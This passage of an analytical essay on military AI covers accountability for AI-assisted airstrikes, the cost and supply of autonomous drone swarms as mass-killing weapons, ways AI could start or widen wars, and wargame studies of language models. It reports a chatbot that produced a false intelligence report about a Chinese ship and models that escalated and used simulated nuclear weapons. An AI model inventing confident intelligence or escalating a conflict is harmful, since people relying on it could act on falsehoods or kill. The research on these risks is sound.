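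The AI part of that claim comes from an interview with Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. According to Bloomberg, she said algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for the night's strikes. She spoke of the strikes as a group and did not mention al-Qaim. She also said the software helped find possible targets but not verify them. Her statement makes AI involvement in al-Rawi's death plausible but does not establish it. Airwars also cites an American official who said crews attacked a few targets that appeared only as the mission began. There is no public record of whether the car was one of them.

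When the journalists asked, Central Command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. The second answer greatly weakens the first, since finding no indication of AI use means little if nobody kept records of it. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, told The Independent that the military was evidently not recording its targeting assessments. That may be so, but the records might also exist in classified files that a spokesman cannot access.

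Sources disagreed at first about whether al-Rawi was a civilian. Most said he was, but one listed him among a militia brigade's dead. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a two-line letter of condolence, which did not describe the strike. The family has received no explanation of his death, and his brother says they received no payment. Central Command maintains that its review found no errors in how analysts vetted the target or estimated the danger to civilians.

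### What an investigator would need

Six records would settle most of the doubts in both cases. The table shows what each would reveal and what is publicly known about it for Minab.

| Record | What it would reveal | Known for Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which software ran that day | Maven, version not public |
| Inputs | What information the software had | Old coding as a military site; the 2019 note was in another system |
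| Recommendation | Whether the software proposed, ranked or merely displayed the target | Not public |
| Confidence | How strongly the data matched, and what threshold applied | Not public |
| Reviewer's action | Who checked the target, for how long, and which alerts they dismissed | Staff reportedly ignored warnings; no names or times |
| Order | Who approved the strike, and what they had seen | Not public |

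The model version is easy to overlook. Since the strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven for detecting outdated intelligence, so an investigator who ran the Minab file through today's software might see a warning that nobody saw in February. The inputs matter too, because a database entry may also have changed.

No state is publicly known to require all six records for every strike, although armed forces routinely document orders. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 applies the Defense Department's AI principles to weapons, including one that staff should be able to audit methods and data sources. It does not require a log for each attack or cover decision-support software such as Maven. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk civilian systems but exempts systems used only for military purposes. According to Airwars, the US agency that runs Maven's image-recognition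 algorithms now puts a standard label on intelligence made with AI. The label could show whether AI contributed, which would have helped in al-Rawi's case, but not whether anyone checked the AI's output.

Militaries have good reason to withhold such logs from the public, since an enemy could learn from them how to hide, but secrecy is a poor reason not to keep logs at all.

### Errors that nobody investigates

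Existential-risk researchers have their own reason to care about accountability. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, because it would have no chance to learn from the error. If so, smaller failures are among the few sources of practical experience, and an army that does not investigate them loses that experience. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false alarms in American nuclear forces, found that secrecy and fear of blame often kept the organisations involved from learning.

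Staff at Minab, where the target was a school, reportedly trusted an old record, ignored warnings under time pressure and assumed that software was doing a check. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the same habits could lead an officer to make a far more dangerous misidentification. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, so the lessons matter to other armies too.

Public blame can make it harder to learn from mistakes, and a military can change without accepting blame. A soldier who expects punishment may hide a near miss, which is why many airlines let pilots report mistakes in confidence. The US military seems to have changed its practice without accepting responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir's new tools have found some anomalies, according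 to a person familiar with them. But outsiders cannot check how well these changes work, and the changes may encourage staff to rely even more on software to catch outdated records.

Accountability is also not enough by itself to prevent similar errors. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because US databases did not show that the embassy had moved. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation. Twenty-seven years later, American targeting data still listed a primary school as part of a military base, although the two had been separate for about a decade.

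## Could autonomous weapons kill millions of people?

Killing large numbers of people has usually required many killers. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which at least half a million died in about 100 days. Nuclear weapons are the best-known exception, and only nine states have them. Some researchers fear that cheap autonomous drones will become another exception, because one person could launch a million of them without recruiting or persuading an army.

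### A weapon that needs no army

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in a 2020 essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, that small drones that find and kill people by themselves would be weapons of mass destruction. He uses the term for weapons that let one person kill many people directly, with very little support from others. Guns, tanks and aircraft don't qualify, because the deaths they cause rise roughly in line with the number of people using them. Aguirre worries much less about autonomous weapons that attack tanks or warships, whose victims are more likely to be soldiers.

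The institute had already made a film about the idea, *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt people down. Kallenborn (2020) reports in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. A sequel followed in 2021. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the first film, said he wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction automatically, "because you can launch as many as you want".

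Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, agreed that the technology existed. But he called the film's other premises "questionable" at best and "completely fanciful" at worst (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians, that all defences would fail, and that terrorists would get hold of military models. According to Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Russell, the institute's Max Tegmark and others replied that states might well want large drone forces and that defence is difficult. In his last contribution to the debate, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre noted that several non-state groups had launched mass drone attacks within a few weeks.

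Kallenborn, a consultant writing for a US Air Force research centre, uses the term "weapon of mass destruction" more narrowly. He counts drones as a swarm only if they communicate and adjust to one another without human direction, and he applies the term only to swarms that are armed and fully autonomous. Such a swarm could kill very many people and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He expects the largest swarms to be autonomous because no army could supply a pilot for each of 100,000 attack drones.

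Aguirre and Kallenborn would draw opposite conclusions from better recognition software. On Kallenborn's account, a swarm that learned to spare civilians would be less clearly a weapon of mass destruction. Aguirre thinks more selective weapons are more likely to be used, because an attacker could choose victims by ethnicity, clothing or identity and leave the buildings standing. Aguirre's view is more convincing on this point, because a weapon that killed only members of one ethnic group could still kill a million people.

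### What a million deaths would cost

Maas and colleagues examine Aguirre's estimate of what it would cost to kill people with drones. If each drone costs $100 and half the drones kill one person each, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. Aguirre doubles the total to cover delivery, bringing it to $40 million, or $400 per death. At the same rates, killing one million people would take two million drones and cost $400 million.

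The calculation is easy to extend to an attack that meets defences. If defences stop a share i of the drones, and a share s of the rest kill one person each, then

drones needed = deaths / (s × (1 − i))

cost = drones needed × price × 2

The first row of the table shows Aguirre's assumptions scaled up to one million deaths. The others change one or more of them.

| Price per drone | Share stopped | Share of the rest that kill | Drones needed | Cost |
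|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | 50% | 2 million | $0.4 billion |
| $500 | 0% | 50% | 2 million | $2 billion |
| $500 | 0% | 20% | 5 million | $5 billion |
| $500 | 75% | 50% | 8 million | $8 billion |
| $500 | 90% | 20% | 50 million | $50 billion |

The last attack costs 125 times as much as the first, although none of the assumptions behind it is extreme. Doubling the price of the drones is also a crude way to estimate the cost of delivering them, which depends more on distance than on the price of each drone.

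A price of $100 per drone now looks too low. *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a 2026 essay that restates the mass-killing argument, puts the cost of today's small attack drones at $500. According to Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom*, the United States' $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme is due to buy just under 200,000 drones by February 2027. That is more than $5,500 each if the whole budget is spent on drones.

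Evidence from Ukraine suggests that two drones per death is also too low. In July 2026, TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* reported an unverified claim by Mykhailo Fedorov that drone operations had helped to kill or badly wound about 167,000 Russian soldiers since the start of the year. Most estimates put Ukraine's production at 5 to 10 million drones a year. At that rate, it would have used roughly 15 to 30 drones per casualty, and more per death, since some of the casualties survived.

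Ukraine's figure is 15 to 30 drones per death, but soldiers hide, and many of its drones attack vehicles or only carry cameras. People in an unprepared city would be easier to kill, so an attack there would probably take fewer drones per death, though more than two. The number would rise once people learned to stay indoors.

### The supply argument three years on

In 2023, Maas and colleagues did not expect autonomous weapons to cause a global catastrophe soon, and one of their main reasons was limited supply. They cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

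Ukraine alone now builds that many in a few hours. Independent analysts estimate that it made about 4 million drones in 2025 and will make 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. The forecast evidently did not include small quadcopters carrying explosives, which have since become the most common attack drones in Ukraine. Maas and colleagues did consider this possibility, noting that consumers had bought about five million drones in 2020 and that an attack on a catastrophic scale could become possible if the whole commercial drone industry switched to making weapons.

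Other estimates of Ukraine's output in 2026 are higher, and many count only first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small attack drones that a pilot steers by live video. Forsal.pl reports plans for 7 million FPV drones, while a serving soldier and former member of parliament gives 8 to 9 million in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky claims 10 million drones of all kinds. Some of these figures may describe what factories could make with enough funding. *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), for instance, reports the combined capacity of more than 160 companies. But production is growing. Deliveries to the defence ministry were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

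Estimates of Russian drone production are much less certain. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited intelligence that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. The first figure is a plan and the second seems to describe output, but they are too far apart to put much trust in either.

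China is usually said to make about 2 million drones a year, nearly all of them civilian. That figure probably understates what it could do in a war, because other countries depend on its parts. Travis Metz, who runs the American programme, told Reuters that the "vast majority" of the drones the US had bought earlier probably had Chinese motors.

On Aguirre's assumptions, two million drones would be enough to kill a million people. Ukraine produces that many in about four or five months, so the supply argument no longer holds for a large state at war.

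### What still stands in the way

Most of these millions of drones need a pilot, so using them to kill on a large scale still takes an army. According to UNN's *Russia overfulfilled state order for long-range drones, producing over 400 UAVs daily*, Russia's drone forces had 80,000 members in January 2026 and were due to grow to 165,500 within the year. Autonomy would remove the need for pilots. Autonomous weapons are hard to use lawfully because their software cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians, but this would do little to protect civilians from an attacker who wants to kill indiscriminately.

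Range is a harder limit. In a discussion headed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a critic of Aguirre's essay objected that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres, while consumer models with a range of several kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. Small attack drones have since become cheaper for the distance they cover, but they still cannot reach another country's cities from far away. They have to be carried by something larger, which is easier to detect and shoot down. 24 Канал's *Росія планує виробити понад 7 мільйонів FPV-дронів у 2026 році* (2026) reported in May that Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed five Russian drones carrying FPV drones.

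Explosives are less of a problem for a state already at war. Maas and colleagues pointed out that giving each drone more firepower would make munitions the scarce item instead. But the Russian plan that Syrskyi described included 7.8 million warheads, more than one for every FPV drone.

States that want to threaten cities also have other weapons. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. Aguirre's estimate of $40 million for a drone attack that kills 100,000 people is roughly competitive with that, but at $500 per drone the same attack would cost $200 million. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so", but might still appeal to states that cannot obtain nuclear material. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Maas, Matteucci and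 Cooke had called swarms "uncompetitive". Kallenborn adds that drones make a poor strategic deterrent, because a threat has to be reliable and many kinds of defence work against drones.

### How well do defences work?

The 2026 essay claims that 75% of drones never reach their targets. It gives this as a point in favour of drones, since the remaining quarter have been decisive in Ukraine. But much of the protection against drones comes from jamming, which is much less effective against autonomous ones. Defenders have to stop those physically, with guns, nets, lasers or other drones.

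Ukraine reported shooting down 3,500 drones in May 2026 (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*). Calculating a success rate would also require the number launched. Russia was planning to raise the share of jet-powered drones in its strikes to half. Some of the new models fly at about 500 kilometres per hour, which makes them harder to shoot down. Ukraine has responded with faster interceptors.

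Defending against drones also takes many people. Syrskyi said Russia was urgently forming four regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries to counter Ukrainian drones, beyond its approved plans. Jackson, in *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst*, expects the United States and its NATO allies to struggle as swarms grow.

These forces mostly protect troops, capitals and industry. Kallenborn listed 537 counter-drone systems on the market by 2020, but he expected civilians to have little or no protection. An attacker can send every drone to one town, so a defender would need interceptors near every town. The short range of cheap drones partly offsets this advantage by limiting where an attack could begin. No one has tested any of these defences against hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones at once, so the 75% and 90% in the table are only illustrations.

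### Armies

A major power could afford any of the attacks in the table except perhaps the last. Zelensky said Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027, citing Russian documents that he said Ukrainian intelligence had obtained (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

The larger question is why anyone would use autonomous weapons to kill so many people. Massacring an enemy's civilians rarely wins a war, and it invites retaliation in kind. Aguirre answers that drones would leave a conquered city intact and habitable, making them more useful than nuclear weapons for seizing territory. Readers of the 2026 essay suggested that a weak state might instead build a drone force to deter attack, as North Korea did with nuclear weapons. Such a force could kill on a huge scale if deterrence failed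 or someone gave the wrong command.

Drones can also kill very large numbers of people without any plan for a massacre. If Fedorov's claim is right, Ukrainian drones were killing or badly wounding Russian soldiers fast enough to reach a million casualties in about three years. Pilots steer most of those drones, so the war has shown that cheap drones can kill on a large scale, but not yet that a few people can do it alone.

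### Terrorists

Non-state groups have used drones for years. During the battle of Mosul, the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month. In January 2018, drones attacked Russian bases in Syria in an early mass raid. Kallenborn counts 13 drones and Turchin counts 31. Russia said nobody was hurt.

These numbers are far below two million. A group planning such an attack would have to buy or build the drones, test them repeatedly and store them, all without anyone noticing. Commenters on the 2026 essay argued that intelligence services are good at catching plots that need this much coordination, and that terrorists have simpler ways to kill crowds. Maas and colleagues also thought a non-state group was unlikely to reach a global scale or prepare undetected.

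The essay replies that groups would not need to develop the weapon. Once several armies mass-produce autonomous drones, some will reach militias through smuggling or from friendly governments, as happened with the Iranian drones that the Houthis fly from Yemen. This is a good reason to expect attacks with hundreds or perhaps thousands of drones, but it does not explain how a group would acquire and deliver millions.

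Drones that carry chemical or biological agents are a separate concern, which War on the Rocks' *Drones of Mass Destruction* and Maas and colleagues both raise. The death toll from an attack would depend mainly on the agent, so drone prices and production figures are of little help in estimating it. Maas and colleagues consider the existing research too preliminary for firm conclusions.

### Governments attacking their own people

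Several of the obstacles largely disappear when a government attacks people it already rules. It controls the territory, so it can move drones by road, and its victims have no air defences. It can spread the killing over months, so it needs fewer drones at any one time. It may also hold registers, photographs and phone records that identify the people it wants to kill.

Kallenborn warned that "particularly nefarious states" might want swarms as genocidal weapons, because software can detect some visible signs of ethnicity. Such software would make many mistakes, but a government bent on genocide might not care.

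Governments have committed genocide with rifles, machetes and starvation, so they do not need drones for it. Drones would mainly replace the people who do the killing. The organisers in Rwanda needed well over 100,000 people who were willing to kill or could be pressed into it, and some of those they approached refused or hid their neighbours. With autonomous drones, a government that could not find enough killers might go ahead anyway. Armies that obey only a small group pose a related danger.

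Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide only briefly, as under-explored cases in which their reassuring conclusion might not hold. These cases deserve more attention than terrorism because they are where killing a million people would require the fewest new capabilities. However, a genocide within one country would not meet their definition of a global catastrophe.

### How much of the 2023 verdict survives?

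Maas and colleagues accepted that autonomous drones could in principle cause mass casualties in cities. This now looks achievable for a large state within a few years, because the factories exist and mainly the software and means of delivery are missing. However, no state is publicly known to be building millions of autonomous drones to kill people. A critic of Aguirre's essay made a similar observation in 2020 and took it as a sign that the weapon was less easy or useful than the film suggested.

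Maas and colleagues' judgement that drones alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon still seems right, but it now depends on the range of drones, the defences against them and the motives of those who might use them, all of which could change. A million deaths across several regions would probably require a war between major powers, in which drones would be one weapon among many. Turchin and Denkenberger, whose work Maas and colleagues discuss, similarly expected large drone forces to cause widespread instability more than catastrophic destruction.

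Extinction is far less likely. At two drones per person, killing everyone alive would take more than 16 billion drones, or about 1,600 years of production at the 10 million a year that Zelensky claims. Turchin argued that drones would need to cost less than $10, perhaps less than $1, fly more than 1,000 kilometres and get past defences. They would also have to be built to kill civilians, and before much more advanced AI was developed. Today's drones cost $500, 50 times his higher price limit. He also overestimated how fast production would grow, citing a projection that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021.

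Turchin nevertheless puts the chance of extinction from drone swarms at around 1%. He does not derive this number, and his own conditions suggest it is too high. He thinks it much more likely that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. Aguirre also worries most that autonomous weapons might start or escalate a war by accident, and less about the massacre he calculated.

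## How could military AI start a war or widen one?

Military AI could help to start a war that no government planned, or widen an existing one, in five main ways. Automated forces may react to each other too fast for leaders to stop them. A government may misread a rival's act because it cannot tell whether a person chose it, or may mistake an accident for an attack. Wars may become easier to start if fewer soldiers die in them, and fear of falling behind may push governments to use systems that are not ready. Each of these involves a series of steps, any of which may not happen. If there are five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the series leads to war only about 3% of the time.

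### Forces that react to each other

In one possible scenario, two navies have autonomous patrol boats in the same strait. One boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing vessel, and the other navy's software classifies the turn as an attack and fires. Boats on both sides shoot back, and several are sinking within a minute. Leaders then learn of a battle none of them ordered and treat it as the start of a war.

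Something similar has happened in the stock market. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe close to a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, and prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one important market for five seconds. No comparable institution could make two hostile navies pause.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame with human players for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). According to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with lead author Yuna Wong, the game set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody intended. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

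The step from skirmish to war is the weakest in this chain. Machines can fire only the weapons that leaders have deployed and authorized them to use, and once the nearby boats have sunk, someone must decide to send more. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, published by a Harvard study group in December 2025, warns that autonomous weapons cut the time between detecting a target and firing from minutes to seconds, but that does not by itself give a president less time to decide on war. The danger is greater if leaders have given machines permission to return fire along a whole front.

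### Acts that nobody may have chosen

In a crisis, governments communicate partly through what their forces do, such as flying bombers near a border to show resolve or withdrawing a ship to show restraint. If an uncrewed aircraft crosses the border, the rival's leaders have to guess whether a president ordered it, a local commander ordered it, or software picked the route. They may respond to a threat that nobody intended, or dismiss a deliberate warning as a malfunction.

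In RAND's wargame, players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. The signal works only if the other side can see the setting, but a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person is steering it. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. Software trained to spot a flanking move, for instance, might misclassify a retreating ship as an attacking one.

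The chain of events continues only if the two governments fail to clear up the confusion. Usually one can ask what happened and the other can explain that its drone strayed. An explanation helps much less if the governments expect each other to lie, or if the attack that the drone seems to signal would arrive before the reply.

### Accidents taken for attacks

A more direct danger is that a malfunctioning machine kills a rival's people and the rival's leaders retaliate before they can find out whether it was an accident. Breaking Defense describes a tabletop wargame, run by CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution, about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The CNAS scholar who wrote the resulting report argues that current rules for ships and aircraft are inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable when nobody is aboard. The players concluded that the United States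 and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones even if China refuses to, or agrees and then cheats. That seems sensible, because a drone that keeps its distance prevents some collisions whatever the other side does.

Leaders have often declined to retaliate for deadly accidents. In November 2022, during a Russian barrage against Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Poland, a NATO member. Some early reports blamed Russia, but Poland and its allies waited for evidence and within a day concluded that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably gone astray. A Ukrainian drone that hit an oil facility in Latvia in May 2026 did not lead to fighting either. Both weapons came from a friendly state, which made restraint easier. But China also did not retaliate with force when the United States bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999, even though it doubted the American explanation that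 the bombing was a mistake. An accident is most likely to start a war if leaders already expect an attack.

### Wars that cost fewer soldiers' lives

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons will make it politically easier to start a war. If machines replace soldiers, an attacker loses fewer of its own people, voters object less, and governments start more conflicts. A weak country that cannot kill enough of the attacker's soldiers to deter it may turn to terrorism or assassination. Between countries of similar strength, small clashes become more common and some escalate. These risks increase as the weapons improve. Greater precision does not answer the argument, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues deliberately assume that the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers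 would.

The position paper presents no new data, but other research supports the early steps of its argument. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's own research casts doubt on the last step, from small clashes to large wars.

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. The scenarios were identical except that four teams lost a Predator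 drone, while the other three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard.

All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there was a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes would all be in the crewed group. One player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still wanted to discourage further attacks, and their plans included fighter escorts, diplomatic protests and a show of force. In a separate survey of 158 US officers, respondents also preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

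The results support the claim that uncrewed aircraft can dampen a crisis, but their scope is limited. The players were American, the countries were invented, and people controlled the drones remotely. The experiments also tested how a state responds when it loses a machine, so they do not show how it would respond if an autonomous weapon killed its soldiers.

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflict more frequent but make each conflict less likely to escalate. The total risk of war depends on the size of both effects. If drones halve the chance that an incident leads to war but double the number of incidents, the total risk hardly changes. If they triple the number of incidents instead, the risk rises by about half. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to do this calculation for real crises.

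Lin-Greenberg's findings also complicate Simmons-Edler and colleagues' proposal to keep a significant number of soldiers on the battlefield alongside the machines. Leaders might be more reluctant to start a war if soldiers were present, but a war could be harder to stop once soldiers had died. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also concede that if an aggressive power built autonomous forces that nothing else could counter, other states might need such forces to deter it.

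### The fear of falling behind

Garcia (2026), in the Global Challenges Foundation's survey *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, describes how a race to deploy military AI could add to these dangers. Governments keep their military AI secret, rivals assume the worst, and each side fields systems before testing them enough. The Belfer Center calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. Hasty deployment makes accidents and misreadings more likely, though it does not start a war by itself.

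Governments are in a hurry to adopt military AI. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and remove bureaucratic barriers. This haste may not put dangerously unreliable weapons in the field, because commanders have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that might miss the enemy or kill their troops. They may be less wary of office software. A chatbot that summarises reports looks harmless, so an army may give it to thousands of staff without the tests it would demand of a missile.

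Neither Garcia's chapter nor the Belfer Center's paper estimates how likely the dangers it describes are. Garcia warns that people could become observers while machines escalate a conflict, but offers no experiment or incident to support this. The Belfer Center paper's only experimental evidence of escalation comes from language models playing a wargame. The paper also describes possible benefits of AI, such as systems that pause an attack when they detect civilians. Both works are more useful as lists of risks to investigate than as evidence that war has become more likely.

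### When striking first looks safer

The fear of a surprise attack can tempt a government to attack first. Suppose striking first would cost it *a*, including the retaliation it expects, and being struck first would cost it *b*. Peace costs nothing, and *p* is the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival will attack if it waits. The expected cost of waiting is then

p × b + (1 − p) × 0 = pb

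Striking looks better when *a* is less than *pb*, which means

p > a / b

If *a* = 40 and *b* = 100, the government strikes once it puts the chance of attack above 40%. If AI halves *a*, for example by finding most of the rival's missile launchers before they can fire, the threshold falls to 20%. A government that believed the chance was 30% would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though its rival's behavior had not changed.

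If the rival realises that its enemy's threshold for attacking has fallen, it has more reason to expect an attack and so more reason to strike first. That in turn gives the enemy more reason to do the same. Thomas Schelling analysed this loop in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

AI could also raise the threshold. If better defences cut *b* from 100 to 50 and *a* stayed at 40, the government would wait until it thought the chance of attack was above 0.8. But defences that weaken a first strike may also weaken retaliation, which would lower *a* and cancel some of the benefit.

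The model omits much of what happens in a crisis. To keep the peace, a government usually has to accept some loss, such as making concessions or watching its rival grow stronger. The chance that the rival attacks depends partly on what the government does, since putting its forces on alert could deter the rival or frighten it into attacking. Leaders can also negotiate, or hide and disperse their forces. They know *a* and *b* only roughly at best, and some would refuse to start a war that might kill millions even if the calculation came out in favour of it.

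### Could better intelligence keep the peace?

Governments sometimes go to war because they misjudge each other's strength or intentions, so AI that gave them a truer picture could prevent some wars. Lin-Greenberg cites the "deterrence by detection" argument that if drones spot an enemy's mobilisation early, the defender can prepare and the enemy loses the hope of surprise. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that an algorithm that has learned from past crises should treat war as unlikely, because few of them led to war.

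In early 2023 CSIS tested how knowledge of a rival's AI affects a crisis. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. CSIS scripted the rival's actions, which escalated over three rounds from a standoff to limited strikes on the ally and then to attacks on the players' own radars, satellites and airfields. CSIS randomly chose which players received intelligence on the rival's AI, and the rest knew only that the rival had AI.

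The two groups' responses were about equally forceful on average in the first round, but in the last round, players who did not know the rival's capabilities chose stronger conventional attacks. The groups never differed significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

CSIS says its findings run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but its game cannot test that view because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS itself suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. The difference in the last round is also weak evidence, because it was the only significant one in six comparisons. At the usual 5% standard, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. Still, the result is consistent with Garcia's argument that secrecy leads rivals to assume the worst.

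Better intelligence can also make leaders more willing to act on it. Suppose a rival is preparing an attack in 5% of crises. A warning system detects 90% of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other crises. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 32%

A government with a threshold of 0.4 would wait after an alarm. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, an alarm would mean an 83% chance of attack, and the government would strike. In about 1% of crises, it would then attack a rival that had planned no attack, which it would never have done with the original system. A government with a threshold of 0.2 would strike after an alarm from either system, so the improvement would reduce its mistaken attacks from 9.5% of crises to about 1%.

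### The Chinese cargo ship

No public evidence shows that AI started or widened a war in 2025 or 2026. AI helped the United States strike Iran faster, but nothing published shows that software prompted the decision to go to war. The closest known case is a near miss that CNN reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources.

During the spring campaign against Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. According to Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Without checking the answer, the analyst used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report. Commanders trusted the report because of its format, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. According to 24ur's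 *CNN*, a Slovene summary of the story, officials didn't examine the report closely until just before the operation, when they found that AI had helped to write it.

Accounts differ on how far the operation went. Truthout's *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* reports that the military had already deployed aircraft, while 24ur describes them as ready. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) and *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) both rely on CNN's sources, so the wide coverage does not confirm the incident. In early October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still said the incident had not been independently verified.

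One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war", but that claim is hard to judge. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, inspectors found no such ingredients, and the dispute stayed diplomatic. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if someone had been shot, but China would still have had to decide whether to fight.

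The near miss does not fit any of the five mechanisms well. Machines did not outpace people, and the United States would have acted deliberately on a false belief that AI had produced while doing work meant to reduce misperception. Keating (2026) uses the incident in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* to argue that a human in the loop offers only limited protection. People relayed the false report, but people also stopped the operation. They had time to check because a cargo ship is slow and was not about to attack anyone.

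## What do language models do when they play leaders in a nuclear crisis?

Researchers test this by giving a language model a written description of a crisis and a list of possible actions, then asking it to choose for a country's leader. Most models tested escalate at least sometimes, and several have launched simulated nuclear weapons. But the rates of escalation and nuclear use vary so much with the model, the wording and the rules of the game that no single figure describes what AI does in a nuclear crisis.

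### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of a language model in charge of eight invented countries. They ran the game with five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each game lasted 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

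All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The countries tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. A model's level of aggression changed when the researchers asked it to act out a discussion among the players instead of just naming the team's choices.

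Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies. The studies now matter mainly for their methods and, in the second case, for a rare comparison of models with people.

### Payne's tournament

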